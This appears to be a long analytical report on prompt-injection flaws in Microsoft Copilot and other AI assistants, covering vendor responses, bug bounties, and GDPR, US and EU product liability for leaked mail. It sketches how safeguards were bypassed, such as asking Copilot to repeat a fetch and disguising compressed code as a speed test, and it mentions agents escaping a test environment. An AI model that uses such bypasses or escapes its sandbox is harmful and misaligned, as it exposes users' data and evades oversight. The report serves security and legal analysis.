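Press accounts disagree about SearchLeak's severity score. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) reports that Microsoft marked it critical but gave it a CVSS score of 6.5, while the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) gave it 7.5. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* says the NVD entry shows 6.5, not 7.5.

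The Hacker News is right. Microsoft's entry lists the severity as "Critical" and the base score as 6.5. The change history in CVEFeed's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) shows that the NVD received Microsoft's rating on 4 June and added its own on 8 June. The Next Web probably saw Microsoft's rating, which the NVD displays next to its own.

The two scores differ by a single judgement. For a flaw like this one, CVSS adds a number for impact to a number for how easy the flaw is to exploit, and rounds the sum up to one decimal place:

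base score = impact + 8.22 × V × C × P × U

Microsoft and the NVD agreed on the route of attack (0.85), its complexity (0.77) and the privileges the attacker needs (0.85). They also agreed that the impact was a serious loss of confidentiality and nothing else, which is worth 3.60. They disagreed on whether the victim has to do something for the attack to work. Microsoft judged that the victim does, so it set user interaction at 0.62, which gives 3.60 + 2.84, rounded up to 6.5. The NVD set it at 0.85, the value for no interaction, which gives 3.60 + 3.89, rounded up to 7.5.

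Microsoft's score of 6.5 is more accurate because the victim had to click a link. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* (2026) also attributes the difference in scores to this click.

Microsoft rated SearchLeak "critical" on its own severity scale, although its CVSS score of 6.5 is medium. Security.NL's *Microsoft 365 Copilot-lek maakte via één click diefstal e-mails mogelijk* points out that flaws which only disclose information seldom get the top rating. Microsoft's entry doesn't explain the rating, but it seems fair for an attack that could read a company's mail, calendar and files. A security team that sorts its work by CVSS score alone would have treated it as a medium flaw.

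Microsoft scored its own flaw, EchoLeak, higher than the NVD did, at 9.3 compared with 7.5. Microsoft judged that the damage reached beyond Copilot itself and that an attacker could also alter some data. The NVD gave EchoLeak the same score as SearchLeak, even though only SearchLeak required a click.

The remaining scores are close together. ChatMate's escape scored 8.8 and ReLeak's sandbox flaw 8.6. CoSnitch (CVE-2026-24301) scored 8.8 according to United Nations University, which labels it critical although the scale puts 8.8 in the high band. Like SearchLeak, CoSnitch needed a click, but it scored more than two points higher, perhaps because it could change Copilot's memory as well as read data. The scores are of little help in judging which attack would have harmed a particular victim more.

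Some CVE entries have no score. When Cato published ReLeak on 3 December 2026, two of its three CVE numbers were still marked "reserved", meaning they had been assigned but had no public record. Microsoft had fixed those two flaws on 11 and 15 November. A delay of a few weeks is not serious in itself, but during that time customers who looked up the numbers would have found nothing from Microsoft, and the only detailed description came from Cato.

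### The confidential emails that Copilot summarised

In January 2026, a fault in Microsoft's code caused Copilot Chat to summarise emails labelled confidential, with no attacker involved. Companies can put a sensitivity label on an email and set a data loss prevention (DLP) policy, which stops software from processing labelled material. Copilot Chat ignored both for messages in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders.

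The Stack reconstructed the timeline from Microsoft's alerts to customers:

- 21 January: the earliest date Microsoft gives for the fault.
- 3 February: Microsoft logs the problem, finds a "code issue" and starts to deploy a fix within three hours.
- About 10 February: Microsoft tells customers that the problem has existed since 21 January.
- About 17 February: the news site BleepingComputer reports it, and it becomes widely known.
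- 18 February: Microsoft says it is contacting "a subset" of affected users.
- 19 February: the fix is still spreading to the remaining systems, though some customers report that it works.

Customers therefore had an official notice two weeks before the press did, but most seem to have missed it. The first alert said only that Copilot Chat was "improperly summarizing email messages", which sounds like a complaint about bad summaries. A later version, quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft 365's buggy Copilot 'Chat' has been summarizing confidential emails*, was much plainer and mentioned both the labels and the DLP policy. Microsoft hasn't said how many users the fault affected.

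In a statement to The Stack, Microsoft said the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see". This is probably correct in the sense Microsoft meant, since Copilot showed people emails they had written themselves. Microsoft also said that its data protection policies "remained intact", which is harder to reconcile with its own alert that Copilot was processing emails despite a configured policy. Microsoft did not answer The Stack's questions about whether Copilot had taken any data out of an organisation or leaked sensitive information across boundaries inside one.

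The statement also leaves out one reason for such a policy, which is that an assistant can't leak a confidential email to an attacker if it never reads it. While the fault lasted, a successful injection could have reached messages that the company had put off limits. Nobody has reported that this happened, but an employer relying on labels to limit the damage from an attack would have had less protection than it believed.

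Tony Redmond, who writes a long-running guide to Office 365, told The Stack that the fault was an "embarrassing security glitch" and blamed poor code review. He added that it doesn't make labels or DLP policies bad. The cloud governance specialist Harry Mylonas argued that a customer's security in a shared service is only as good as the provider's latest code change. He has a point, because the customers had followed all of Microsoft's instructions.

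### When the vendor says it isn't a vulnerability

A vendor can also close a report without repairing anything. The reasons vary, and some are better than others.

**Google** declined a report in September 2025 from the security company FireTail, which had shown that Gemini obeyed text written in characters invisible to people. An outsider could place such text in an email or a calendar invitation. Google said an attacker could use this only for social engineering, meaning to trick a person. That reason is weak because the assistant itself reads the hidden text. FireTail also found that ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude resisted the trick, so a defence was evidently possible.

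Perplexity rejected a report from LayerX in August 2025. LayerX had built a link that made the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser collect data from connected services, such as Gmail, and send it to an outside server. Perplexity replied that it could not identify any security impact. Microsoft fixed the flaw that allowed Reprompt, much the same kind of attack, which Varonis reported four days later.

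**Anthropic** has both rejected and accepted such reports. In early 2026, LayerX showed that a calendar event could make Claude's desktop app run code on the user's computer if the user had installed extensions that could read the calendar and run commands. Anthropic declined to fix this because users choose these extensions and grant their permissions, which put the issue outside its threat model, the list of dangers a product is supposed to withstand. In October 2025, the blog Embrace The Red reported that Claude could upload a user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account. Anthropic first closed the report as a model behaviour issue outside the scope of its security programme, but a few days later said this was a mistake and that such data theft was in scope.

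The early 2026 version of the security policy for **OpenClaw**, the open-source agent, put prompt injection on its own out of scope. A report had to show that the attack also got past a boundary such as the login or the sandbox. OpenClaw's developers assume that one trusted person runs the agent on their own machine and accepts the risk. Volunteers do much of the work on the project, and they could hardly treat every email that fools a model as a separate bug. The policy openly states what the software doesn't protect against, but few people who install a popular assistant read such policies.

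Anthropic and OpenClaw both rely on the user's consent as a defence. This is reasonable for an extension that someone deliberately installed after a clear warning. It is less convincing when the user agreed to two harmless-looking permissions, to read a calendar and to run commands, and the danger comes from combining them, because the vendor can better foresee the combination.

When a vendor refuses to act on a report, users have one advantage: the researcher can publish straight away, and people can then remove the extension or disconnect the account. CoSnitch's users did not have that chance for about eight months.

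### What the bounty programmes pay for

Bug bounties affect which flaws researchers look for and report. The four large vendors now follow broadly similar rules: they pay for prompt injections that harm someone else's data or account, but not for those that only make the model produce odd output for the person who typed them.

Microsoft's bounty programme for Copilot offered up to $30,000 after an expansion in early 2025. The $48,000 for ChatMate exceeded that limit, so Microsoft presumably paid it under its rules for Azure, its cloud platform. The escape flaw was in software that Azure uses for much more than Copilot. Rubrik counted five issues across four Microsoft products and warned that the escape flaw could give an attacker control of other machines in Azure.

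Google opened a separate reward programme for AI vulnerabilities in October 2025. The highest base reward, $20,000, was for attacks that make an AI product change a victim's account or data without permission, and an especially good report could earn up to $30,000 in total. Jailbreaks and prompt injections that affect only the content of an answer didn't qualify, and Google asked people to report them through the product instead.

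OpenAI added a programme for safety problems in March 2026. It covers third-party text that hijacks a user's agent and makes it leak sensitive information or take a harmful action, if the attack works at least half the time. Anthropic accepts security reports about data theft through prompt injection, as its reversal in the Embrace The Red case showed, and handles jailbreaks in a separate programme.

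OpenAI's threshold is understandable, since its staff have to reproduce what they pay for and language models sometimes misbehave at random. But it excludes attacks that would be serious in a mailbox. An email that works one time in ten wouldn't qualify, although an attacker who sent ten would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once if the attempts were independent. A researcher who finds such an email has little financial reason to spend a week reporting it, and a criminal could still use it.

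All four companies change these rules often, and the amounts here are those from the announcements.

### Has there been "too little progress"?

Cato's researchers made this charge against Microsoft after ReLeak. Infosecurity Magazine reported the charge but described Microsoft's reaction as prompt. The two judgements are compatible, since Cato was criticising Copilot's design and the magazine was describing how Microsoft handled three reports.

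In response to EchoLeak, Microsoft told Fortune that it had fixed the problem and was adding "defense-in-depth measures". Defence in depth means using several protections, so that an attack that gets past one still has to get past the next. Once a vendor accepts that models will sometimes be fooled, layered protection is about the only sensible approach.

Layered defenses help less when an attacker can defeat them one at a time. Suppose there are four layers and each independently stops nine attacks in ten. Then one blind attempt in ten thousand succeeds. But a researcher with a Copilot account can work on one layer until they find a way past it, then reuse that method while working on the next, so the effort for each layer adds up instead of multiplying. EchoLeak worked roughly like that, getting past the classifier, the link filter, the content security policy and the citations.

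Some of the protections were also easy to bypass. In Reprompt, Copilot removed a secret from the first web address it fetched but not from the second, so Varonis told it to do everything twice. In ChatMate, Copilot refused to run suspicious code, then ran the same code after Rubrik compressed it and called it a speed test. Microsoft could have found both problems by testing its protections for an afternoon or so, without first solving prompt injection.

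Eleven months after EchoLeak, a new Microsoft product also had an image leak, which further supports Cato. Willison (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, describes this flaw from May 2026. The Copilot Cowork agent could email the user's own inbox without approval. The message could contain images from outside servers, which could leak data in the usual way when the user opened it. The data could include OneDrive links that let anyone with them download the file.

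Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, argued at the time of EchoLeak that agents need a redesign, or at least a clear separation of instructions from data. The tests of CaMeL support his view on security, but they also show that the design leaves more tasks unfinished. Cato's charge would be stronger if Cato had estimated how much usefulness Microsoft should have given up.

Rubrik's account gives the best evidence for layered defences. The researchers first had to escape a sandbox that had no internet connection and no way to reach other users' sessions. Even after they took over the underlying machine, they couldn't reach any other customer's data, because Azure had given them a separate machine. An attacker would have had to trick each victim individually. The separate machine was the layer that held, and it didn't depend on a model recognising an attack.

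## Duties under privacy and breach notification law

Many people whose messages leak have no contract with the vendor, so privacy law is often their best way to get information or compensation. The main statute in the EU is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and the UK still applies a very similar version. It covers any information about an identifiable person, which includes nearly every email. An organization's duties under it depend on whether it counts as a controller or a processor.

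In one hypothetical case, an accounting firm gives its staff an assistant that reads their mailboxes. A hostile email makes the assistant send client correspondence to a stranger, including emails about one client's tax debts and another's cancer treatment. In a second hypothetical case, Tomás connects his personal Gmail account to a consumer assistant, and a similar email makes it send out his friends' messages, including one about a divorce.

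### Who is responsible for the mail

The accounting firm is the controller, because it decided that an assistant should read client mail and for what purpose. The vendor is a processor as long as it handles the mail only on the firm's instructions. Mondaq's *Privacy Corner* (2026) also describes an AI supplier working under a data processing agreement as a processor. The employee who typed the request is neither, because staff act under the firm's authority.

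When an AI assistant leaks personal data, the UK organisation using it is responsible for reporting the breach. The vendor is also exposed, because the GDPR's security duty binds processors directly and people can claim compensation from them. The newsletter secureagentics says an organisation mostly cannot pass the blame to the AI company, which is right about reporting but understates the vendor's exposure.

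Each party's role depends on what it does, whatever the contract calls it. A vendor that also uses the mail for its own purposes, such as training a model, becomes a controller for that use. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, wants a case-by-case analysis. Its clearest recent statement of this is in the draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), which concern the collection of training data and so apply to AI assistants only by analogy. The UK regulator, the ICO, lists the difficulty of determining these roles along the supply chain among the new risks of AI agents.

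Tomás's position is different because the GDPR doesn't apply to a person's "purely personal or household activity". Reading friends' messages with an assistant almost certainly qualifies, so the friend who wrote about her divorce can't bring a GDPR claim against him. But the EU Court of Justice has refused this exemption to a woman who published details about fellow parish volunteers on the internet (*Lindqvist*, 2003) and to a man whose home security camera also filmed the street (*Ryneš*, 2014). Tomás didn't choose to publish anything, so the theft probably doesn't change his position. If he also ran a business from the same mailbox, the exemption wouldn't cover his customers' messages.

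The GDPR's household exemption doesn't extend to the vendor. Under Recital 18, the regulation still applies to controllers or processors that provide the means of processing personal data for household activities. The recital doesn't specify whether the vendor is a controller or a processor, and the friends' right to be told about the leak depends on which it is.

If the vendor is only Tomás's processor, it has to report a breach to him as the controller, and he has no legal duty to tell anyone. If the vendor is a controller, it must report the breach to a data protection authority and sometimes to the friends as well. Most vendors of consumer assistants seem better classed as controllers. Tomás chose to switch the connector on, but the vendor decided which tools the model gets, how long to keep copies and what the assistant remembers. One could argue that the vendor is still a processor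 because Tomás alone decides why anyone's mail gets read, and no ruling seems to have settled the question for AI assistants yet.

The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (4 December 2026) supports treating vendors as answerable to non-users. The Irish commission, the lead EU supervisor for several global technology companies, drew attention to people who write to someone with a connected mailbox and probably don't know about the agent. Several companies had planned to train models on private messages, and the commission obtained commitments that they won't. Training would clearly have made them controllers. The statement doesn't settle their role when the assistant simply answers the user, and it doesn't discuss leaks caused by prompt injection.

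### What a hacked controller has to prove

Article 32 of the GDPR requires controllers and processors to take security measures appropriate to the risk. They must consider the state of the art, the cost, and the nature and purposes of the processing. The article also mentions regular testing of the measures.

The EU Court of Justice (CJEU) gave the main judgment on what this means after an attack in *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (C-340/21, 2023). In July 2019, Bulgarian media revealed that hackers had broken into the national tax agency's system and that personal data from it were online. The attack affected more than 6 million people, and several hundred sued. One woman claimed 1,000 leva (about €510) because she feared that someone would misuse her data, or blackmail or even kidnap her. The agency answered that it had taken the necessary precautions and that the attackers weren't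 its employees. A Sofia court dismissed her claim, partly because she hadn't proved a failure in the agency's security. Bulgaria's Supreme Administrative Court then asked the CJEU how to interpret the GDPR.

The CJEU held that a successful attack doesn't by itself prove that the security was inappropriate, because the GDPR aims to reduce the risk of breaches, not eliminate it. But the controller has to prove that its measures were appropriate. A national court must first identify the risks, with their likelihood and severity, and then examine whether the measures suited them, including how the controller applied them and what effect they had in practice. An expert's report may help, but the court can't treat one as automatically decisive.

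This allocation of the burden helps the firm's clients because they don't have to find out how the email manipulated the assistant, which would be nearly impossible without the vendor's logs. The firm must explain what it knew about prompt injection, which permissions it gave the assistant and why it thought they were safe enough. It will need the vendor's test results for this, and the GDPR requires their contract to oblige the vendor to supply the information needed to show compliance. The CJEU's judgment concerned a controller and relied on the accountability principle, which applies only to controllers, so a client who sues the vendor as a processor may have to prove more.

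### Whether a known weakness can count as appropriate security

The firm connected its mailboxes to a model that, as vendors admit, may never be fully resistant to prompt injection. The firm's best defence is that the CJEU requires measures to avoid breaches only "in so far as it is at all possible". No vendor sells an immune model, so the state of the art includes models that sometimes fail. Similarly, companies may lawfully use email even though staff fall for phishing.

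This defence should defeat the claim that connecting any assistant to a mailbox is unlawful. It is much weaker as an answer to a particular leak, because the state of the art also includes measures outside the model, such as narrower access, lists of allowed destinations and designs that plan before reading the mail. These can stop leaks that the model lets through. A firm that knows about the weakness also has to assume a higher likelihood of a leak in the first stage of the court's analysis. A company that knows staff fall for phishing has to limit what one stolen password opens, and the same reasoning applies to an assistant.

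The drawbacks of stricter security still count in the firm's favour. Strict separation left many more ordinary tasks unfinished in the tests by He and colleagues. A court could accept this as a reason not to use it to protect meeting invitations. The court would find that reason harder to accept for a mailbox full of medical details, particularly if the firm could have kept the folders containing them away from the assistant with little effort or expense.

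The vendor's defence would also depend on the type of failure. If a newly worded prompt injection causes a well-tested model to put a client's name in a reply, the vendor may be able to show that its measures were appropriate. But a web page that runs any prompt contained in a link is an ordinary design mistake, and the fact that prompt injection is unsolved does not excuse it. That fact also would not explain a delay as long as Microsoft's in repairing CoSnitch.

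The GDPR also requires a controller to carry out a data protection impact assessment before using data in a way that is likely to create a high risk for people. If the risk would remain high despite the controller's measures to reduce it, the controller must consult the data protection authority before starting. An accounting firm that gives an assistant access to clients' health information should probably at least write the assessment. Skipping it would weaken the argument that everyone knew about the risk and accepted it.

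National Law Review's *UK regulator launches call for evidence on agentic AI* (2026) lists as an open question how organisations can ensure appropriate security when they may be unable to predict whether an agent will fetch malicious prompts.

### Compensation and the fear of misuse

Under Article 82, anyone who suffers damage because of an infringement is entitled to compensation. A data breach without an infringement isn't enough.

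In C-340/21 the tax agency argued that it couldn't be liable for what criminals had done. The CJEU held that this isn't an automatic defence. The controller has to prove that it is "in no way responsible", for example by showing that its own failing didn't cause the damage. Suppose a court found that the accounting firm had failed by switching off the confirmation step for outgoing mail. If the data left through an image address, the step would never have appeared, so switching it off didn't cause the leak. The firm would still have to defend its other choices, such as letting the assistant read outside mail while answering questions about clients.

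The CJEU held that fear of future misuse can be damage, even if nobody has misused the data yet. The damage doesn't have to reach a minimum level of seriousness, but the national court must check that the fear is well founded in the circumstances. In *MediaMarktSaturn* (2024), a shop had handed a customer's documents to the wrong person and got them back within about half an hour. The court held that a purely hypothetical risk of misuse didn't justify compensation when the other person hadn't learned what was in the documents.

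An injection leak is closer to the Bulgarian case, since someone took the messages on purpose. The client with cancer could reasonably fear that a stranger will use the information. Someone whose mailbox had an unrepaired flaw has a much weaker claim, because their mail may never have been taken.

Compensation per person is likely to be small. In a case about data scraped from Facebook, Germany's Federal Court of Justice indicated in 2024 that around €100 could be adequate for loss of control over data alone. At that rate, a firm with 2,000 affected clients would owe €200,000 if all of them claimed. Few would sue alone for €100, so the total a firm pays depends largely on whether national law lets clients sue together.

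Where both the firm and the vendor are liable, a client can demand the whole sum from either, and the one who pays can recover a share from the other. A processor is liable only if it broke a duty that the GDPR places on processors or acted against the controller's lawful instructions. Copilot's summaries of confidential emails in January 2026 arguably went against such instructions, because the customers had set a policy that should have kept Copilot away from those emails. A customer's employee would still have to show some damage.

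Tomás's friends can claim compensation from the vendor under Article 82 of the GDPR even though Tomás is exempt. If the vendor is a controller, it bears the burden of proving that its security was appropriate.

### Who has to be told, and when

The GDPR has three notification duties, in Articles 33 and 34.

| Duty | When it applies | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Processor tells controller | Any personal data breach | Without undue delay |
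| Controller tells the data protection authority | Unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk | Without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware |
| Controller tells the people affected | The breach is likely to create a high risk for them | Without undue delay |

In the first case, the vendor must tell the firm, and the firm must tell the authority. Disclosure of the tax debts and the cancer treatment probably creates a high risk for those clients, so the firm must tell them too. Its report to the authority must describe the breach, roughly how many people and records it affected, the likely consequences and the firm's response. The firm can supply missing details later, and may well need to if only the vendor can tell which emails were leaked.

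In the second case, a vendor that is a controller would have to write to Tomás's friends if the risk to them was high. The vendor may have their addresses because its assistant read their mail. A message from a company they have never dealt with would seem strange, and it would reveal that Tomás uses the assistant. The GDPR allows a public announcement instead if contacting people individually would take disproportionate effort.

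A flaw is not necessarily a breach. When researchers demonstrate an attack on their own test accounts, nobody else's data leak, so a vendor that repairs the flaw and finds no sign of abuse has nothing to report under Article 33 of the GDPR. This is why customers may hear so little about flaws such as EchoLeak. The rule is sensible in general but works badly for attacks that leave hardly any trace. The 72 hours start when the controller becomes aware of a breach, which under the EDPB's general guidelines means reasonable certainty that an incident has compromised personal data. An employer that can't see what happened in the vendor's cloud may never reach that certainty. Recital 87 refers to measures that establish immediately whether a breach has taken place, so keeping no logs that could reveal an injection would be hard to defend.

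The European Commission proposed relaxing the second duty in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. Controllers would have 96 hours to report breaches and would report only those likely to create a high risk. National governments, acting through the Council of the EU, backed both changes on 21 October 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that negotiations can begin only once the European Parliament has agreed its own position, so the old rules still apply. Part of the confusion may come from the package's AI-related element, which the EU adopted on 29 June 2026, according to Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* (2026).

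A lawyer quoted by White & Case (2026) expects the extra day for reporting to make very little difference, since first reports are necessarily vague. The higher reporting threshold would matter more for injection leaks. A stolen batch of meeting invitations creates some risk for the people named in them, but perhaps not a high one. The firm would probably report it now, but could choose not to under the new rule. Authorities would then not hear about such small leaks, which might be the first sign that someone is attacking many customers of the same assistant. The EDPB and the EU's own data protection supervisor nevertheless support both changes, according to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus* (2026).

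### What regulators have said about agents

The ICO has gone furthest in applying existing law to agents. In a January 2026 report, it said organisations are responsible for the agents they develop, deploy or integrate, and warned against connecting agents to databases they don't need for the task. The report isn't formal guidance (Inside Privacy, 2026). In October the ICO issued a call for evidence on agents. Its official Richard Nevinson said that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*).

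According to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026), the ICO's call for evidence raises the concern that injected malicious instructions could spread across connected systems. The ICO expects an organisation to choose an agent's level of autonomy deliberately, and to set permissions and approval thresholds that match what the agent could do with personal data. It also suggests registering each agent to an owner. The accounting firm would do well to have taken these steps before a court examines its measures.

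These expectations suit employers better than private users. The ICO conceded in its January report, as quoted by secureagentics, that placing governance on end users "is unlikely to be workable in all cases". In an ICO blog post, *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers*, Malcolm (2026) asks the companies behind consumer agents to build in privacy from the start. He also advises users to connect only the accounts they need and to check what the agent remembers. The ICO plans to publish guidance in spring 2027.

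The Dutch authority took a blunter approach. On 12 February 2026 it warned against OpenClaw and similar open-source agents because of the risk of data breaches and account takeovers, according to PPC Land (2026). A warning may be the most it can do for many private users. If Tomás ran OpenClaw on his own computer, he would be exempt, and the volunteers who wrote the software would be neither controllers nor processors because they would handle none of his data. The company that provides the language model would receive the text of his mail and have duties for that text, but it may have had no say in which tools OpenClaw gave the model.

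### The United States

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR. Every state has a breach notification law, which usually applies when someone acquires a person's name together with an item from a fixed list, such as a Social Security number, a driving licence number or bank details with an access code. The company that owns or licenses the data must notify the people affected, while a company that only holds the data for another must notify that other company. Since January 2026, California has normally required companies to notify individuals within 30 days of discovering a breach.

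If the accounting firm were American, most of its duties would therefore depend on what the stolen emails contained. Tax documents often contain Social Security numbers, which every state's breach notification law covers. California's law also covers medical information such as the cancer treatment, but not every state's does. The leak of the email about the divorce would usually not require notice.

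California also lets people sue over some breaches without proving a loss. Under section 1798.150 of its Civil Code, part of the California Consumer Privacy Act, a consumer can claim between $107 and $799 per incident, or actual damages if they are greater. The claimant must show that the business failed to maintain reasonable security, whereas in C-340/21 the CJEU placed the burden of proof on the controller.

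The right to sue covers a name combined with a listed item, much as in the notification law, and an email address combined with a password or security answer that opens the account. It doesn't cover the text of an email on its own. Another section of the Act classifies the contents of a person's email as "sensitive personal information", but the right to sue uses the shorter list. An email can still qualify if it contains a name with a diagnosis or passport number, or the password to the account. It is less clear whether a stolen password-reset link qualifies, since it opens the account but isn't a password.

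The claim also covers only information that wasn't encrypted or redacted. This condition does little to protect the vendor, because a model has to work on readable text and an attacker usually receives a readable copy too. The size of the defendant matters more, because the Act mostly applies to companies with annual revenue above roughly $26 million or a large trade in personal data. It therefore covers the big vendors but leaves out many small accounting firms.

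A separate federal law, HIPAA, covers health data. Bush and Gray's *Prompt Injection Hacking* treats an injection that leaks electronic health records as a HIPAA breach that triggers the law's notification duties. Those duties would apply to a hospital that uses an assistant, but not to Tomás, and they would apply to an accounting firm only if it handled the records on a healthcare provider's behalf.

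The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act even when the leaked text isn't a type of data listed in breach notification laws. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits deceptive and unfair business practices, and a false security claim is deceptive if it matters to customers. In 2020 the FTC alleged that Zoom had misled users about the encryption of their calls, and Zoom settled. A vendor that promised outsiders could never reach a connected mailbox would run the same risk.

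A practice can be unfair even if the vendor made no false claim. The FTC must show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers can't reasonably avoid it, and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. A federal appeals court confirmed in the *Wyndham* case in 2015 that poor data security can qualify. Injection fits the second condition well, particularly for Tomás's friends, who can't disconnect an assistant they have never heard of. The vendor would argue that the benefits of assistants that read mail outweigh the injury. That argument would be weak if a simple fix, such as waiting for the user to submit a prompt from a link, would have prevented the leak.

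The FTC's powers are narrower than those of European authorities. It generally can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5 of the FTC Act, and individuals can't sue under the Act. It usually reaches a settlement that requires the company to run a security programme for years, and the company faces fines if it breaks the terms.

### Whether any regulator has acted on an injection leak

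By early December 2026, no data protection authority in the EU or the UK, nor the FTC or any US state, appeared to have announced a fine or an order over a leak caused by prompt injection. The nearest steps concerned other problems. The ICO has made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta about recent incidents in agent testing, according to TLT's *The ICO's Agentic AI Call For Evidence* (2026), and ten large AI developers committed to improving their data protection. TLT singles out an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and got into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, with no stranger's email involved.

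The lack of cases is unsurprising, since most known injection leaks are demonstrations. European authorities don't strictly need a victim, because Article 32 applies before anything leaks. An authority could examine a vendor's security based on a published attack such as SearchLeak, which would give it a detailed description of the flaw. It could also demand the vendor's logs and test results, which Tomás and the accounting firm can't obtain as easily.

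## Claims against the vendor for a defective product or negligence

People whose messages have leaked can also sue the vendor without relying on the GDPR. In a product liability claim, they have to prove that the product was defective, even if the manufacturer was careful, while in a negligence claim they have to prove that the vendor was careless. Courts and legislators developed both kinds of claim mainly for injuries and damaged property, so the hardest part of a case about leaked messages is often showing a kind of harm that the law compensates.

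### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, replaces rules from 1985. It covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. A claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not fault.

Software counts as a product whether it runs on the user's computer or in the vendor's cloud, and providers of AI systems count as manufacturers. A free assistant is also covered if a company supplies it commercially. Open-source software developed outside a commercial activity is exempt. This exemption would probably cover the volunteers behind OpenClaw, but a company that built OpenClaw into a commercial product would be liable for OpenClaw's defects.

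A manufacturer is also liable for defective components from other companies if it authorised or consented to their integration. That probably includes a connector that the vendor offers in its own menu, but not an extension that the user found elsewhere, because merely making a connection technically possible doesn't amount to consent.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect. Courts must consider foreseeable use, the effect of other connected products and safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements. Under Recital 32, a vulnerability can make a product defective. A warning doesn't remove a defect, so a notice that the assistant "may follow instructions in emails" would not protect the vendor.

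The test for a defect concerns the safety of the whole product, so it may not be enough for a vendor to argue that nobody is entitled to expect an assistant that is never fooled. Most people would expect that an incoming email can't make the assistant send the contents of their mailbox to an attacker, and limits on outgoing data can often prevent this even when the model is fooled. Under the Directive, a safer competing product or a later update isn't enough on its own to prove a defect.

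Vendors have a defence if the state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover. This won't help much with prompt injection, which was named in 2022, because the defence depends on whether anyone could have discovered the defect, not whether anyone knew how to fix it. A vendor might argue that nobody could have found a particular attack route, but Aim's researchers found the Teams server route in EchoLeak from outside the company.

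The attacker's crime doesn't reduce the vendor's liability, because Article 13 rules out a reduction when a third party's act contributed to the damage. Recital 55 gives the exploitation of a cybersecurity vulnerability as an example.

### Getting the evidence

Only the vendor can usually see what a hijacked assistant did, so the Directive's rules on evidence matter a great deal here. They work as follows:

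1. The claimant presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, such as a strange email in the inbox and proof that a stranger has the leaked text.
2. The court orders the vendor to disclose relevant evidence that it holds, with protection for trade secrets. The court can require the vendor to present it in an understandable form.
3. If the vendor doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It does the same if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned.
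4. Once there is a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect.
5. If the case is still excessively difficult to prove, for example because of its technical complexity, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. Claimants don't have to explain the inner workings of an AI system.

The vendor can rebut each presumption. It also has to disclose only evidence that it has, so a vendor that never kept the logs can't be punished for withholding them. But if EU or national law required the vendor to build logging into the product, the missing logs would support a presumption of defect.

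### Whether a leaked inbox counts as damage

Disclosure of data alone doesn't count as damage under the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive. Article 6 covers death and personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. Recital 20 distinguishes destroyed or corrupted data from data leaks, and recital 24 excludes privacy infringements and purely financial losses "by themselves".

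In Tomás's case, assume that the assistant was defective and that the Directive applies to it.

| What the injected email led to | Compensation under the Directive |
|---|---|
| A stranger reads a friend's message about her divorce | No |
| The assistant deletes private messages, and Tomás pays to recover them | Yes, including the cost of recovery |
| The assistant deletes them, and Google restores them free of charge | Usually none, because he has lost nothing material |
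| The attacker uses a password-reset email to take money from his bank account | Probably none, because the loss is purely financial |
| The friend develops a medically certified depression because of the leak | Possibly, as a personal injury |
| In the other case, the accounting firm loses clients | No, because only natural persons can claim |

Many people use one mailbox for both private and work messages. Recital 22 of the Directive excludes data that people use for professional purposes, "even if not exclusively so", so a court might have to examine deleted messages one by one. The law firm Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) states that only data used exclusively for work are excluded, but the Directive applies that more generous rule to property, not to data.

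The rule on psychological harm helps few victims. Recital 21 requires medically recognised and certified damage to psychological health that affects the person's general state of health and could require treatment. Embarrassment, anger and ordinary worry aren't enough. If the accounting firm's client became clinically depressed after her cancer diagnosis leaked, she could claim for therapy and lost income, and for her suffering if national law allows it.

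The vendor would argue that this is really a privacy claim. The words "by themselves" in recital 24 help the client, because she is claiming for an illness. She would still have to prove that the leak caused it, and depression may not be typical enough of leaked email for the presumption in step 4 to apply. Under the GDPR, a well-founded fear of misuse can be enough for compensation without a doctor's certificate, so most victims would do better with a GDPR claim. The Directive does not affect their GDPR rights.

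### When an updated assistant becomes a new product

The 1985 rules continue to apply to products that were on the market before December 2026, as ChatGPT and Copilot were. Lawyers never agreed on whether those rules covered software delivered online. But vendors change their assistants constantly, and a "substantial modification" can bring an old product under the new rules. Under Recital 40, software updates and an AI system's continuous learning can count as such modifications.

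If product safety law sets no threshold for what is substantial, a change must meet two conditions to count as substantial. It must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer did not foresee in its initial risk assessment. It must also create a new hazard, change the nature of the existing one or increase the risk.

A security patch does not meet the second condition. Giving a read-only email assistant the ability to send mail or run code probably would. A new language model is harder to classify, because it may change performance a lot while making successful injections rarer.

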